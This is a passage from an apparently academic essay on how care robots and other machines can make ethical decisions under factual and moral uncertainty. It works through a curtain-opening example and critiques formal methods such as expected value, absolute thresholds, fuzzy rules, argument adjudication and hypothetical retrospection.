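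Some philosophers criticise expected value too. Feldman describes how many utilitarians turned to it because nobody can find out which action will actually have the best results, and argues that it gives them no good answer to that problem. Part of the difficulty is that a robot that maximises expected value needs every option, every relevant state, a probability for each state and a value for each combination of option and state. These were easy to supply in the curtain table because they were invented for the example.

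### When the doubt is about values

The case of the undressed user who doesn't mind being seen is a moral counterpart to the drug case. Opening the curtains fully is best on one view of privacy, and refusing is best on the other. Opening them a few centimetres may be second best on both views, and therefore certainly not ideal, but it could still be the sensible choice for someone who can't decide between the two views.

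Some philosophers hold that doubt about morality should not affect what someone does in the way that doubt about facts should. In their view, people's moral beliefs have no bearing on the moral value of their actions. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, uses cases like Jackson's to argue that the apparent differences between the two kinds of doubt come from particular features of the examples. If that is right, a robot can use the same sort of calculation for both.

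Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a calculation that does. For circumstances *cᵢ* and ethical priorities *eⱼ*, the expected utility of an action is

U(*a*) = the sum over all *i* and *j* of P(*cᵢ*) × P(*eⱼ* given *cᵢ*) × *u*(*a* given *cᵢ* and *eⱼ*).

In the curtains example, the circumstances would be "dressed" and "undressed", and the priorities might be autonomy and privacy. Because the formula takes the size of each value into account, it would select the safe drug.

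The meaning of P(*eⱼ* given *cᵢ*) is less clear. Upreti and colleagues describe it as the probability of prioritising an ethical aim in a given circumstance, and also as a weight for how much to emphasise that aim. One carer may be certain that privacy deserves 70 per cent of the weight and autonomy 30 per cent, while another may be unsure which of the two should take full priority and give privacy a probability of 0.7. The formula treats these carers alike, but only the second could learn anything by asking an ethicist. The circumstances also have to be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to 1. A user can be both undressed and distressed, so each *cᵢ* would have to be a full description of her, and the number of descriptions grows quickly.

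### How probable must a violation be?

Some users will reject any trade-off between exposures and refusals. They may hold that a robot must never expose an undressed person to the street without her agreement, however much good the daylight would do. Philosophers call such a ban *absolute*. It is easy to apply when the robot knows whether the user is dressed, but it is not obvious what the ban requires at a credence of 0.2.

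Giving exposure a value of minus infinity doesn't work, because any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity. A one-in-a-billion chance of exposing someone would have the same expected value as exposing them for certain. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney points out a worse problem. If fulfilling an absolute duty has infinite positive value and breaking one has infinite negative value, and every option has some chance of fulfilling one duty and breaking another, then every expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

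*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) sets out three possible answers. Under a zero-risk rule, the ban applies whenever there is any chance of a violation. The care robot would never open the curtains, because no detector can bring its credence down to exactly 0. Under a certainty rule, the ban applies only when the violation is certain. The robot could open the curtains even at a credence of 0.99 if the benefit were large enough, and the ban would almost never apply. The remaining option is a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, where a large enough benefit can justify the action if the credence is below *t*, but nothing can justify it above *t*.

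Anyone who defends a probability threshold has to explain why it falls where it does. Tarsney asks why going to a football match should be perfectly all right if there is a 0.27 chance that it breaks a promise but strictly forbidden if the chance is 0.28. Someone who maximises expected value can explain the switching point of 1/6 as the probability at which two losses balance. An absolutist can't give this explanation because they don't accept that the losses can balance.

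Michael Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a more technical objection with a case about two skiers coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. Under the moral theory in question, you should kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but must never kill someone who threatens them innocently. You can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

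Suppose *t* is 0.1 and each skier has a 0.09 chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is below the threshold, so you ought to take it. But if you take both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − (1 − 0.09)² ≈ 0.17,

which is above the threshold. So you ought to shoot the first skier and you ought to shoot the second, but you must not shoot both.

The same thing happens in a care home if two residents in different rooms ask for open curtains and the robot has a credence of 0.09 that each is undressed. It may open either pair but not both. Small risks also build up over repeated requests. At a credence of 0.01 per request, a robot that opens one resident's curtains every day for a year has about a 97 per cent chance of exposing her at least once. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* gives the example of a weekly risk of a child being tortured, where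 each week's risk is acceptable but the total eventually is not.

Thresholds violate a principle that Huemer states. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like a bomb that someone can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. The principle does cover the residents' curtains, because opening one pair has no effect on what the other pair reveals.

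Expected value satisfies the principle because the values of independent actions add together. If opening each pair of curtains is better than leaving it closed, opening both is better still.

### Replies to the skier case

One reply is to limit the total risk from a series of actions. The robot may open the first resident's curtains, but opening the second's would then exceed the limit. Huemer thinks this leads to absurd results in criminal justice. If it is always wrong to punish an innocent person, any large court system will exceed a limit covering all trials, however careful each jury is. If each juror has a separate limit, two members of the same jury may need different standards of proof because one has served before. In a care home, the robot would have to refuse a request on Friday because of risks it took with other residents on Monday, and the manager could get around the limit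 by sending a different robot.

Perhaps the limit should apply to each person separately, so that no resident may face more than a 10 per cent risk, but risks to different residents aren't added together. This solves the problem of the two rooms, but not that of the resident whose curtains the robot opens every day. Huemer objects that the rule can permit a catastrophe while forbidding a much less harmful alternative. Suppose a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it. Each city has a million civilians. Shooting the man exceeds the limit, but destroying a city doesn't, because each civilian faces a risk of only 10 per cent.

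Defenders of double effect can say that the absolute ban covers only intended harm. People often know what they intend even when they don't know what will happen, so the ban would apply without any probabilities. Huemer answers that you can intend to harm someone without knowing whether he is innocent, so we still have to decide how sure of his innocence you must be for the ban to apply. A robot's intentions are easy to inspect in HERA, because an engineer writes them down. But a robot that opens curtains never intends to expose anyone, so a ban on intended exposure would let it open them however confident it was that this would expose the user, who would have no absolute protection.

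Tarsney defends thresholds differently, by deriving one from a principle that is very hard to reject. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. Choosing the $1 ticket would be strange, even though it pays more if the coin lands heads.

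To apply this to the curtains, give breaking the absolute duty a value of −∞ and fulfilling it +∞:

| | User is undressed | User is dressed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot opens the curtains | −∞ | +2 |
| Robot refuses | +∞ | −2 |

If *p* is the credence that the user is undressed, refusing has a chance *p* of reaching +2 or better, and opening has a chance 1 − *p*. The same comparison applies to every level above −2 and up to +2. At all other levels above −∞, refusing has the better chance. Refusing therefore dominates whenever *p* is at least 0.5, and the robot must refuse. This threshold follows from the comparisons, without anyone having to choose it.

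At a credence of 0.2, however, this argument doesn't stop the robot from opening the curtains, whereas a finite value of −20 does. Treating the duty as infinitely important therefore protects the user less than giving it a finite value. Tarsney answers that 0.5 is only a minimum requirement, to which absolutists may add stricter ones. He admits that the argument gives the same threshold for a white lie as for killing someone, and that few people would let a judge ignore a 0.49 chance of punishing an innocent person.

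The result also depends on counting fulfilling the duty as infinitely good, which seems too high a value for not exposing someone. If it counts as 0 instead, refusing has no chance of reaching +2, and it dominates only when the user is certainly undressed. Tarsney reports that the assumption of infinite value becomes unnecessary if the agent is also uncertain about the background value of all her options, and that the threshold can then be arbitrarily low. An engineer could then no longer look up a single number for the threshold.

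For the skiers, Tarsney suggests judging each choice separately and denying that a combination of choices has any value of its own. You may then shoot both. Critics ask about a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet, and Tarsney replies that this is still two choices carried out with one movement. But if one bullet for both is the only option, there is just one choice, with a risk of 0.17, and it is forbidden. Similarly, if two residents share a room and each has a window, the robot may open both pairs of curtains if each pair has its own motor but not if one motor draws both, although the same people would be on view in either case. Tarsney concedes that this is "extremely counterintuitive".

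Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, is more sceptical of any approach that ignores improbable outcomes, partly because the result depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. For example, a robot that ignores outcomes with a probability below 5 per cent would take a 6 per cent chance of exposure into account. If that chance is divided into a 3 per cent chance that a neighbour sees the user and a 3 per cent chance that a passer-by does, the robot would ignore both.

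Lee-Stronach proves that the critics are right about absolutist theories that judge each act only by its own possible outcomes, without comparing it with the alternatives. Such a theory cannot at once give a verdict on every act, forbid some risks, allow others, and treat morally equivalent acts alike, because a series of permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one. Lee-Stronach argues that theories which compare an act with its alternatives can avoid this problem. They could, for example, forbid every act that fails to minimise a particular kind of wrong. A care robot's verdicts under such a rule would depend largely on which wrongs the rule covers. If exposure is the only one, refusing to open the curtains always minimises it, so the robot would never open them. If the rule also covers disregarding a user's wishes, someone has to specify how the two wrongs compare.

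Huemer proposes giving up absolute bans. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an action with a large but finite weight *W*, a violation with probability *p* counts against it with weight *p* × *W*. Justice and individual rights can still outweigh other considerations in all but extreme circumstances. Tarsney thinks this abandons most of what made the original view distinctive, and *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) rejects multiplying the weight by the probability. It argues that someone who can't know whether a particular act is in her power has different actions available to her than she would with full knowledge, so her choice is not just a riskier version of the same one.

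A very large finite weight also has some of the problems of an infinite one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can dominate decisions under every kind of moral theory. With the care robot's poor detector, this happens once exposure is worse than −216. The robot then keeps the curtains closed even when the detector stays silent, so the user never gets any daylight. The more accurate high-resolution camera moves that limit to −684. So the more serious a household considers exposure to be, the more closely the robot has to watch the user before it can open her curtains.

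## Deciding without a single expected value

To compare expected values, a robot needs one number for how good each outcome is and another for how likely it is. Its designers may have neither. The category "distressed" has no sharp boundary, and sensors can contradict each other without giving any probabilities. Some people refuse to put exposure and inconvenience on one scale, and others don't know which moral theory should supply the values. Researchers have proposed a way around each problem, though some proposals reintroduce expected value at a later step.

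### Degrees of dress and distress

Assadi and Inverardi handle the vague words in the curtain rule with fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth. The robot takes the user's scores for her garments and adds up the highest score in each category, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. With the paper's sample scores, a T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) come to 0.9. This is above the user's threshold of 0.8, so she counts as dressed, though neither garment alone would be enough.

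The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from the formula because it adds each distinct score only once. If a user gave tops and bottoms a score of 0.4 each, the formula would total 0.8 and count her as dressed in both, while the pseudocode would total 0.4 and count her as undressed.

The robot needs more steps to estimate distress. It measures blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and converts each reading into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high". For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 beats a minute is fully medium and one above 180 is fully high, with a gradual shift from medium to high in between. A heart rate of 162 is therefore medium to degree 0.67 and high to degree 0.33. The robot also converts the person's age into degrees of "young", "middle-aged" and "old".

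Rules then combine the four inputs. Under one of them, if the user is old and her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature are all high, her distress is high. A rule applies only as strongly as its weakest condition. If the four degrees are 1, 0.9, 0.33 and 0.8, the rule has a weight of 0.33. Each rule has an output of 0.2 (low distress), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high), and the robot averages them:

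D* = (the sum of each rule's output × its weight) / (the sum of the weights).

In the case study, D* is 0.635, above the 0.6 cut-off for high distress, so the robot would open the curtains even if the user was undressed. Assadi and Inverardi don't show the arithmetic or report a trial with users. They justify the cut-off by arguing that "high" dominates "medium" above 0.6. But if only medium and high rules apply, their formula gives 0.635 when the medium rules have 55 per cent of the weight. "High" would dominate only above 0.65, so by their own reasoning the robot should have kept the curtains closed.

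The heart-rate ranges are doubtful too. For a 40-year-old, 90 to 153 beats per minute is the usual target during exercise, and 180 is the usual estimate of the maximum. A woman sitting in an armchair with a heart rate of 150 would count as medium, even though she might well need a doctor. The robot also can't tell from the readings whether someone is upset or has a fever.

The method does let a user decide for herself what "dressed" means. But the degrees disappear before the verdict: a distress score of 0.60 keeps the curtains closed and 0.61 opens them. The designers also have a lot to fill in. Four inputs with three labels each make 81 combinations, and someone has to choose a level of distress for every one. (The paper's figure of 243 also counts the three possible answers.)

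### A bathrobe and a closed door

A user standing in full view in a bathrobe is dressed to degree 0.8 on the sample scores, so in ordinary fuzzy logic she is undressed to degree 0.2. A better camera would not change either number. When a user is behind a closed door, the robot doesn't know whether she is wearing a dress (degree 1) or nothing (degree 0).

If the robot gives those two possibilities a credence of 0.5 each, the average degree is 0.5, the same as for someone who is clearly wearing only trousers. The robot should treat the two users differently, because it could resolve its doubt about the first by asking a question through the door, but would learn nothing new by asking the second.

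A robot can face both problems at once. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user behind the door wearing a bathrobe, 0.3 to her wearing only a T-shirt and 0.2 to her being naked. The average degree to which she is dressed is 0.52, which is below the threshold, so a robot that averaged first would treat her as undressed and discard its uncertainty. If it applies the threshold to each possibility first, it finds that she is dressed with probability 0.5 and can weigh that probability against the stakes.

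Assadi and Inverardi prefer degrees to probabilities partly because, in winter, a person is more likely to wear socks than a sundress, yet the sundress makes her fully dressed and the socks do not. The example is correct, but it gives no reason to drop either number, because the probability measures what she is likely to have on and the degree measures how much it covers her for the purpose of the rule.

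### Settling conflicting reports

A robot that can't assign a probability to a claim may still be able to rank how strongly it should believe it. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes an adjudicator, a program that receives reports from other machines and must decide whether an ethical principle permits an action. The researchers adapt their levels of belief from *Strength Factors* (2017), a system that covered only one agent's own beliefs.

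| Level | What the adjudicator believes about a claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least one other agent believes it |
| 2 | Believing it is also more reasonable than withholding judgement |
| 3 | Believing it is also more reasonable than believing the opposite |
| 4 | Every agent believes it |

Roughly, one attitude is more reasonable than another if more agents take it. The formal definition is looser, requiring only that some agent believes the claim if any agent takes the rival attitude, so one believer could match any number of doubters. The worked example seems to compare the number of agents instead.

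In that example, a NATO squad wants to destroy an old hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack, but civilians may be inside. The adjudicator applies the principle of double effect. The only condition in doubt is whether the good would outweigh the harm by a large enough margin, and four reports arrive one after another:

| Report | Does the good outweigh the harm? | Level of belief that it does not |
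|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody | No, since there is no attack to prevent | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside | Judgement withheld | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Yes | 1 |
| The low-altitude drone, now repaired, sees civilians with a car engine | No | 3 |

The adjudicator ends at level 3 and rules that double effect does not permit the attack. The level after the second report looks wrong. At that point, one machine believes the condition fails and one withholds judgement, so a plain count gives a tie and the belief should already have dropped to level 1.

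A more serious problem is that the two machines on the winning side contradict each other. The high-altitude drone found the building empty, while the repaired drone found civilians in it. Both other machines disagree with the high-altitude drone about whether anyone is inside, so its report is probably false, yet the squad holds back partly because of it. If the adjudicator discarded that report, one machine would remain on each side and the level would fall to 2.

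Theorists of collective decisions have long known that combining opinions can produce such results. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual preferences into a group ranking meets a few reasonable conditions unless one person's preferences always win, and later work extended the result to judgements of fact. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that their machines supply arguments as well as opinions, so the adjudicator can favour the better argument. This is a good reply in principle, but in the hospital example the levels depend only on how many machines take each side.

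It is also unclear how strongly a robot should believe a conclusion that rests on several beliefs. In the logic that Bringsjord and colleagues use for the example, an agent that believes a set of premises also believes whatever can be proved from them, but this rule doesn't include levels of belief. The obvious addition would give a conclusion the level of its weakest premise. A care robot that believed at level 3 that the user was undressed and at level 2 that someone was outside would then believe at level 2 that opening the curtains would expose her. With many premises, this would make the robot overconfident, because ten independent claims that are each 90 per cent likely to be true have only a 35 per cent chance of all being true.

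Counting reports suits a care robot only if its sensors are about equally good and make different mistakes. If two cameras report that the user is dressed and a thermal sensor reports that she isn't, the robot believes at level 3 that she is dressed, although a blanket may have caused the same error in both cameras. The level also doesn't determine what the robot should do, because it would be 3 whether a mistake meant a moment's embarrassment or a fatal dose of medicine.

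### Defending a choice after each outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed *hypothetical retrospection* for choices with uncertain results. The agent imagines itself at the end of each possible outcome and asks whether its decision was sound, given what it knew when it chose. In one of his examples, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can still defend her choice, because she had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no such defence for passing up the chance of a holiday, so she should toss the coin.

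Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. For every possible outcome of every action, the program generates an argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of a different action defeats that argument if some moral theory answers yes to two questions:

1. Is the other outcome better?
2. Was the other action already the better prospect when the agent chose?

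Under a utilitarian theory, the better action is the one with the higher expected utility, and under a moral rule, it is the one less likely to break the rule. The program searches for an action that is defensible after every outcome. If there is none, it selects the action with the lowest probability of an indefensible outcome.

The test case is an automated university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would mean using their data without their agreement. If the system recommends it, the student uses it with probability 0.6. She passes with probability 0.7 if she uses the book and 0.3 if she doesn't. Her overall chance of passing is therefore 0.54 with the recommendation and 0.3 without it. Recommending the book also carries a 0.05 chance that the other students find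 out their data was used.

| What counts | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of keeping quiet | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Keep quiet |

Kolker and colleagues then added a ban on misusing data, with the student's passing as the only thing of value. Recommending breaks the ban whether or not the student passes, so it is always indefensible. Keeping quiet is indefensible only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The program therefore keeps quiet, because that option is less likely to be indefensible.

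In the first three tests, the program chooses the action with the higher expected value because all the values are on one utilitarian scale. On such a scale, nothing can defeat an argument for the action with the highest expected value, because no other action was a better prospect. Any action with a lower expected value has at least one outcome that the program can't defend. With a single utilitarian theory, hypothetical retrospection therefore gives the same verdicts as expected value, but it also provides an explanation that the robot could offer the person affected.

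The program can also put some values in a higher class, which no quantity of lower values can outweigh. This is meant for cases such as choosing between a holiday in Hawaii and an apple, where nobody can tell how many apples the holiday is worth. But Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher class takes priority even when the chance of achieving it is remote. A person offered a free apple every day for life would have to give them all up for a tiny chance of the holiday.

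For the curtains, suppose the robot has a credence of 0.2 that the user is undressed, so that opening has an expected value of −2.4 and refusing −1.6. The robot can ask itself how it would justify each result:

| What the robot did | What it finds | Value | Can it defend its choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | She is dressed | +2 | Yes: refusing could not have led to anything better |
| Opened | She is undressed | −20 | No: refusing was the better prospect and would have spared her this |
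| Refused | She is dressed | −2 | Yes: the risk of exposing her was too high |
| Refused | She is undressed | 0 | Yes |

The robot refuses. If the detector had stayed silent, the robot's credence would have been only 1/55, and opening would have been the better prospect. If opening then exposed a user, the robot could tell her that the risk had been tiny, but she might not find that a good defence.

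In this example, adding a ban on exposure never changes the robot's decision. The robot still switches from opening the curtains to refusing at a credence of 1/6 that the user is undressed. At a credence of 1/55, opening has a 1/55 chance of being indefensible, because the robot can't defend it if the user turns out to be undressed. But the robot can't defend refusing whether or not the user is undressed, because opening was the better prospect and would probably have led to +2. It therefore opens the curtains.

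The program also counts a refusal as indefensible if the user turns out to be undressed, although a sensible person would be relieved to have refused. This happens because the program compares the outcome with opening the curtains for a dressed user, which was impossible because she was undressed. The program would come closer to how people judge their decisions afterwards if it compared each outcome only with what the other action would have led to in the same circumstances.

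### Stealing insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to multi-step plans and lets stakeholders rank the moral theories. If a higher-ranked theory prefers a plan, objections to that plan from lower-ranked theories don't count. A household could rank the ban on exposure above utility, but the robot would then refuse to open the curtains at any credence above zero. If the household ranked the two equally, the ban would have no effect on the verdict.

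The case of Hal and Carla comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but she has not given him permission to enter her house and take it. In a small version of the case, Hal must survive two hours. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With each death worth −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting −8.4. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, while an absolute ban on theft favours waiting.

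The experiment is more detailed. Hal's delivery is 200 minutes away, and he decides what to do every ten minutes. He may be caught on the way to Carla's house, has to search for the insulin, and can leave her money for it. Kolker and colleagues tried several rankings of the theories. The score in the last column measures how likely the chosen plan is to end in an outcome that Hal can't defend.

| Theories and their ranking | Chosen plan | Score |
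|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's wellbeing, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's wellbeing above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's wellbeing above Hal's | Wait at home | 0 |
| Hal's wellbeing, Carla's wellbeing and a ban on theft, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's wellbeing and a ban on theft without compensation, both above Carla's wellbeing | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

When the two people count equally, Hal steals because his life is in greater danger. The score is above zero, probably because he might take the insulin and die anyway. If Carla ranks above Hal, he must not put her at any risk, so he has to stay at home. Both verdicts are sensible, but they depend heavily on the ranking, which the method leaves to stakeholders.

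Kolker and colleagues also point out that the score falls from 0.237 to 0.147 when the rule allows theft with compensation. But the last two rows differ in Carla's rank as well as in the rule. Compared with the same rankings and no rule about theft, the flat ban adds 0.128 to the score and the compensation rule adds 0.147. So the figures don't show that paying Carla makes the theft easier to defend.

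The score also has a technical weakness. Its formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of arguments that defeat it. An engineer could therefore raise the score, without changing anything that matters, by splitting one outcome of a rival plan into two, such as waiting at home in the kitchen and waiting at home in bed.

The program took less than a tenth of a second on the insulin problem, which has 286 combinations of situation and time. But the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and the program compares every outcome of each plan with those of the other plans. Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

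### Letting context set the weights

Designers who can't choose between moral theories could give each one a weight, such as the share of people who prefer it, and add up the weighted scores. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, object that researchers usually find these weights by asking people about simplified scenarios, and that a theory may deserve less weight in the circumstances a robot actually faces.

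In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains a large stock of insulin, which many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. The right room contains an unconscious patient, who will die if the robot doesn't go in. A survey has given utilitarianism a weight of 0.6 and a rule about helping people in immediate danger a weight of 0.4.

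The robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast of how long the blockade will last is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil represent this with a factor between 0 and 1 for each theory and action. Utilitarianism gets 0.1 for the left room, where it depends on the forecast, and 1 for the right room, where it does not. The rule gets 1 for both. For the left room, the robot multiplies the weights by the factors, which gives 0.06 and 0.4, and then scales them to add up to 1:

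0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13 for utilitarianism, and 0.4 / 0.46 ≈ 0.87 for the rule.

The weights for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version uses the smaller of the weight and the factor instead of their product, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Score under the rule | 0 | 3 |
| Total with the survey's weights | 0.6 | 1.2 |
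| Total with the adjusted weights | 0.13 | 1.2 |

The robot goes to the patient, but it would have done so with the survey's weights too, so the adjustment doesn't change the decision meant to illustrate it.

Szabo and Modgil extend the argument from limited computing power to uncertainty in general. They distinguish doubt about the facts, about whether an action will have its intended effect, and about its wider consequences. They think only the last is likely to count against utilitarianism in particular. Their evidence for this is thin. They rely on an intuition about the trolley case, where the five people on the track might be escaped murderers and the one a scientist about to make a great medical discovery, and on a 2014 paper by the psychologists Kortenkamp and Moore about how people judge utilitarian choices when outcomes are uncertain. Even if people trust utilitarian calculations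 less as uncertainty grows, they may be wrong to do so.

The trolley case doesn't help much either. A stranger on either track could be a murderer or a scientist, but saving the five still has the higher expected value unless there is some reason to think worse of them. The argument about the robot's limits is better, because a small machine's forecast in a burning corridor may be so poor that a simple rule would do more good, even by utilitarian standards.

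This gives the care robot little reason to abandon expected value at the window, because its main uncertainty is about a fact, whether the user is dressed. Other features of the context can also lower the weight of rules. Szabo and Modgil give the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which should not stop an ambulance. A robot in an unfamiliar situation may have reason to distrust both its forecasts and its rules, but if both theories' weights are multiplied by 0.1, their relative weights do not change.

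The method has a stranger consequence, which Szabo and Modgil prove and accept. The robot can choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In a variant of the fire, the rule gives way to a more flexible form of utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates where it doesn't. Ordinary utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the flexible version scores them 4 and 3. Both theories prefer the left room. But the flexible version has a rule for the right room, so it keeps its full factor of 1 there, while every other factor is 0.1. The adjusted totals are

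Left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

Right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61

and the robot goes right.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it seems to count against their conclusion. The usual lesson from Berkeley is that the departmental figures were reliable and the overall figure was misleading, so by analogy the robot should go left.

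Whom the robot rescues can also depend on where the designer sets each theory's zero, which is an arbitrary choice. Adding 3 to both of ordinary utilitarianism's scores makes them 4 and 3. The theory still prefers the left room by one point, but the totals are now 4 for the left room and 3 for the right, so the robot goes left. This happens because the weights differ between the two actions. If they were the same, adding a constant would raise both totals equally and the robot's choice would not change.

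### What the designers must supply

| Method | Inputs from the designers or stakeholders | What these inputs leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | Scores for garments, ranges for body measurements, a level of distress for 81 combinations, two cut-offs | How likely the readings are to be wrong |
| Ranked beliefs | A choice of which reports to count, and a formal account of what each implies for the ethical principle | How reliable each source is, and how strong a belief must be before the robot acts on it |
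| Hypothetical retrospection | Every outcome and its probability, the values and rules of each theory, a ranking of the theories | How unsure the designers are about the values |
| Context-dependent weights | Scores and a starting weight for each theory, and a factor for each theory, action and feature of the context | How to find the factors, and a common zero for the scores |

Ranked beliefs need the fewest numbers, so they are attractive when sensors give only yes-or-no reports. Designers who use them have to accept that two poor sensors can together override a good one. Hypothetical retrospection needs all the inputs that expected value needs and more, so designers would choose it for the explanations it produces or because they want to use several moral theories. Context-dependent weights are the hardest to set responsibly, because Szabo and Modgil don't claim that either way of adjusting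 them matches how people reason or how a robot should.

In the curtains example, the robot can combine fuzzy scores with expected value. The user's scores determine which clothes count as being dressed. The robot estimates the probability that she is wearing such clothes, then compares the expected values of opening the curtains and refusing. Someone must still decide how bad it would be to expose her.

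## Asking, waiting and deferring to a person

A care robot that doesn't know whether the user is dressed can ask her. Asking is an action, like opening the curtains or refusing to, so the robot can compare the expected values of all three.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected value rises if it can learn something before it acts. For a question with several possible replies *r*, it equals

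(the sum over *r* of P(*r*) × the value of the best action after *r*) − (the value of the best action without asking).

If the robot's credence that the user is undressed is 0.2, its best action without asking is to refuse, which has an expected value of −1.6. If it asks and the user always answers correctly, there is a 0.8 probability that she says she is dressed and the robot opens the curtains (+2), and a 0.2 probability that she says she isn't and it refuses (0). The expected value is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, so asking is better if the disutility of asking is less than 1.6 − (−1.6) = 3.2.

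Now suppose her answer is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not she is dressed.

| The user is | She says she is | Probability | The robot | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Dressed | 0.72 | Opens | +2 | 1.44 |
| Dressed | Undressed | 0.08 | Refuses | −2 | −0.16 |
| Undressed | Dressed | 0.02 | Opens | −20 | −0.40 |
| Undressed | Undressed | 0.18 | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

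The total is 0.88, so asking pays if it costs less than 2.48.

Asking the user is useful only if her answer could change what the robot does. If she were right less than about 56 per cent of the time, the robot would refuse regardless of her answer, so it would gain nothing by asking. Asking is also less valuable when the robot has a safe compromise. If it can open the curtains by a few centimetres, which is worth 0.6, a perfect answer adds only 1.0.

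When the detector stays silent, the robot's credence that she is undressed is 1/55, so it would open the curtains without asking. Asking her would add about 0.36 if her answer were perfectly reliable, but nothing if it were right 90 per cent of the time. In the second case, even if she said that she was undressed, the credence would rise only to 1/7, below the switching point of 1/6, and the robot would still open the curtains. That would be absurd, because hardly anyone who is dressed says that she isn't. The error comes from assuming that dressed people answer wrongly as often as undressed people do.

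### Costs that the sum leaves out

One short question probably loses much less than 3.2 points, but the poor detector raises an alarm in 45 of 100 requests, so the user would hear the question almost half the time. In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) asked focus groups of older people and carers about a robot that coaches Marie, a 78-year-old woman with leg ulcers. Most participants found reminders useful, but some worried about a robot that interrupted a thrilling film or kept repeating itself. One older participant said any adult has the right not to be nagged. The number of points a question loses therefore depends on how many the robot has already asked and on what the user is doing.

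"Are you dressed?" can also embarrass the user, since it implies that she may not be. A visitor in the room would also learn what the robot suspects. Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed a caregiver who thought that a robot should not discuss family or health in the hallway. The robot could reveal less by asking "Shall I open them now, or do you need a moment?", but the reply would be weaker evidence about what she is wearing.

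In an emergency, the main drawback of asking is the delay. Someone who has stopped breathing can't wait for the robot to ask whether she wants an ambulance. The robot can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and acting by calling for help while it asks, and cancelling the call if the person says they are fine.

### When an answer is poor evidence

If a user with dementia says that she is dressed whether or not she is, her answer provides no evidence either way. This is true even though a robot with a credence of 0.2 that she is undressed would expect her answer to be right 80 per cent of the time.

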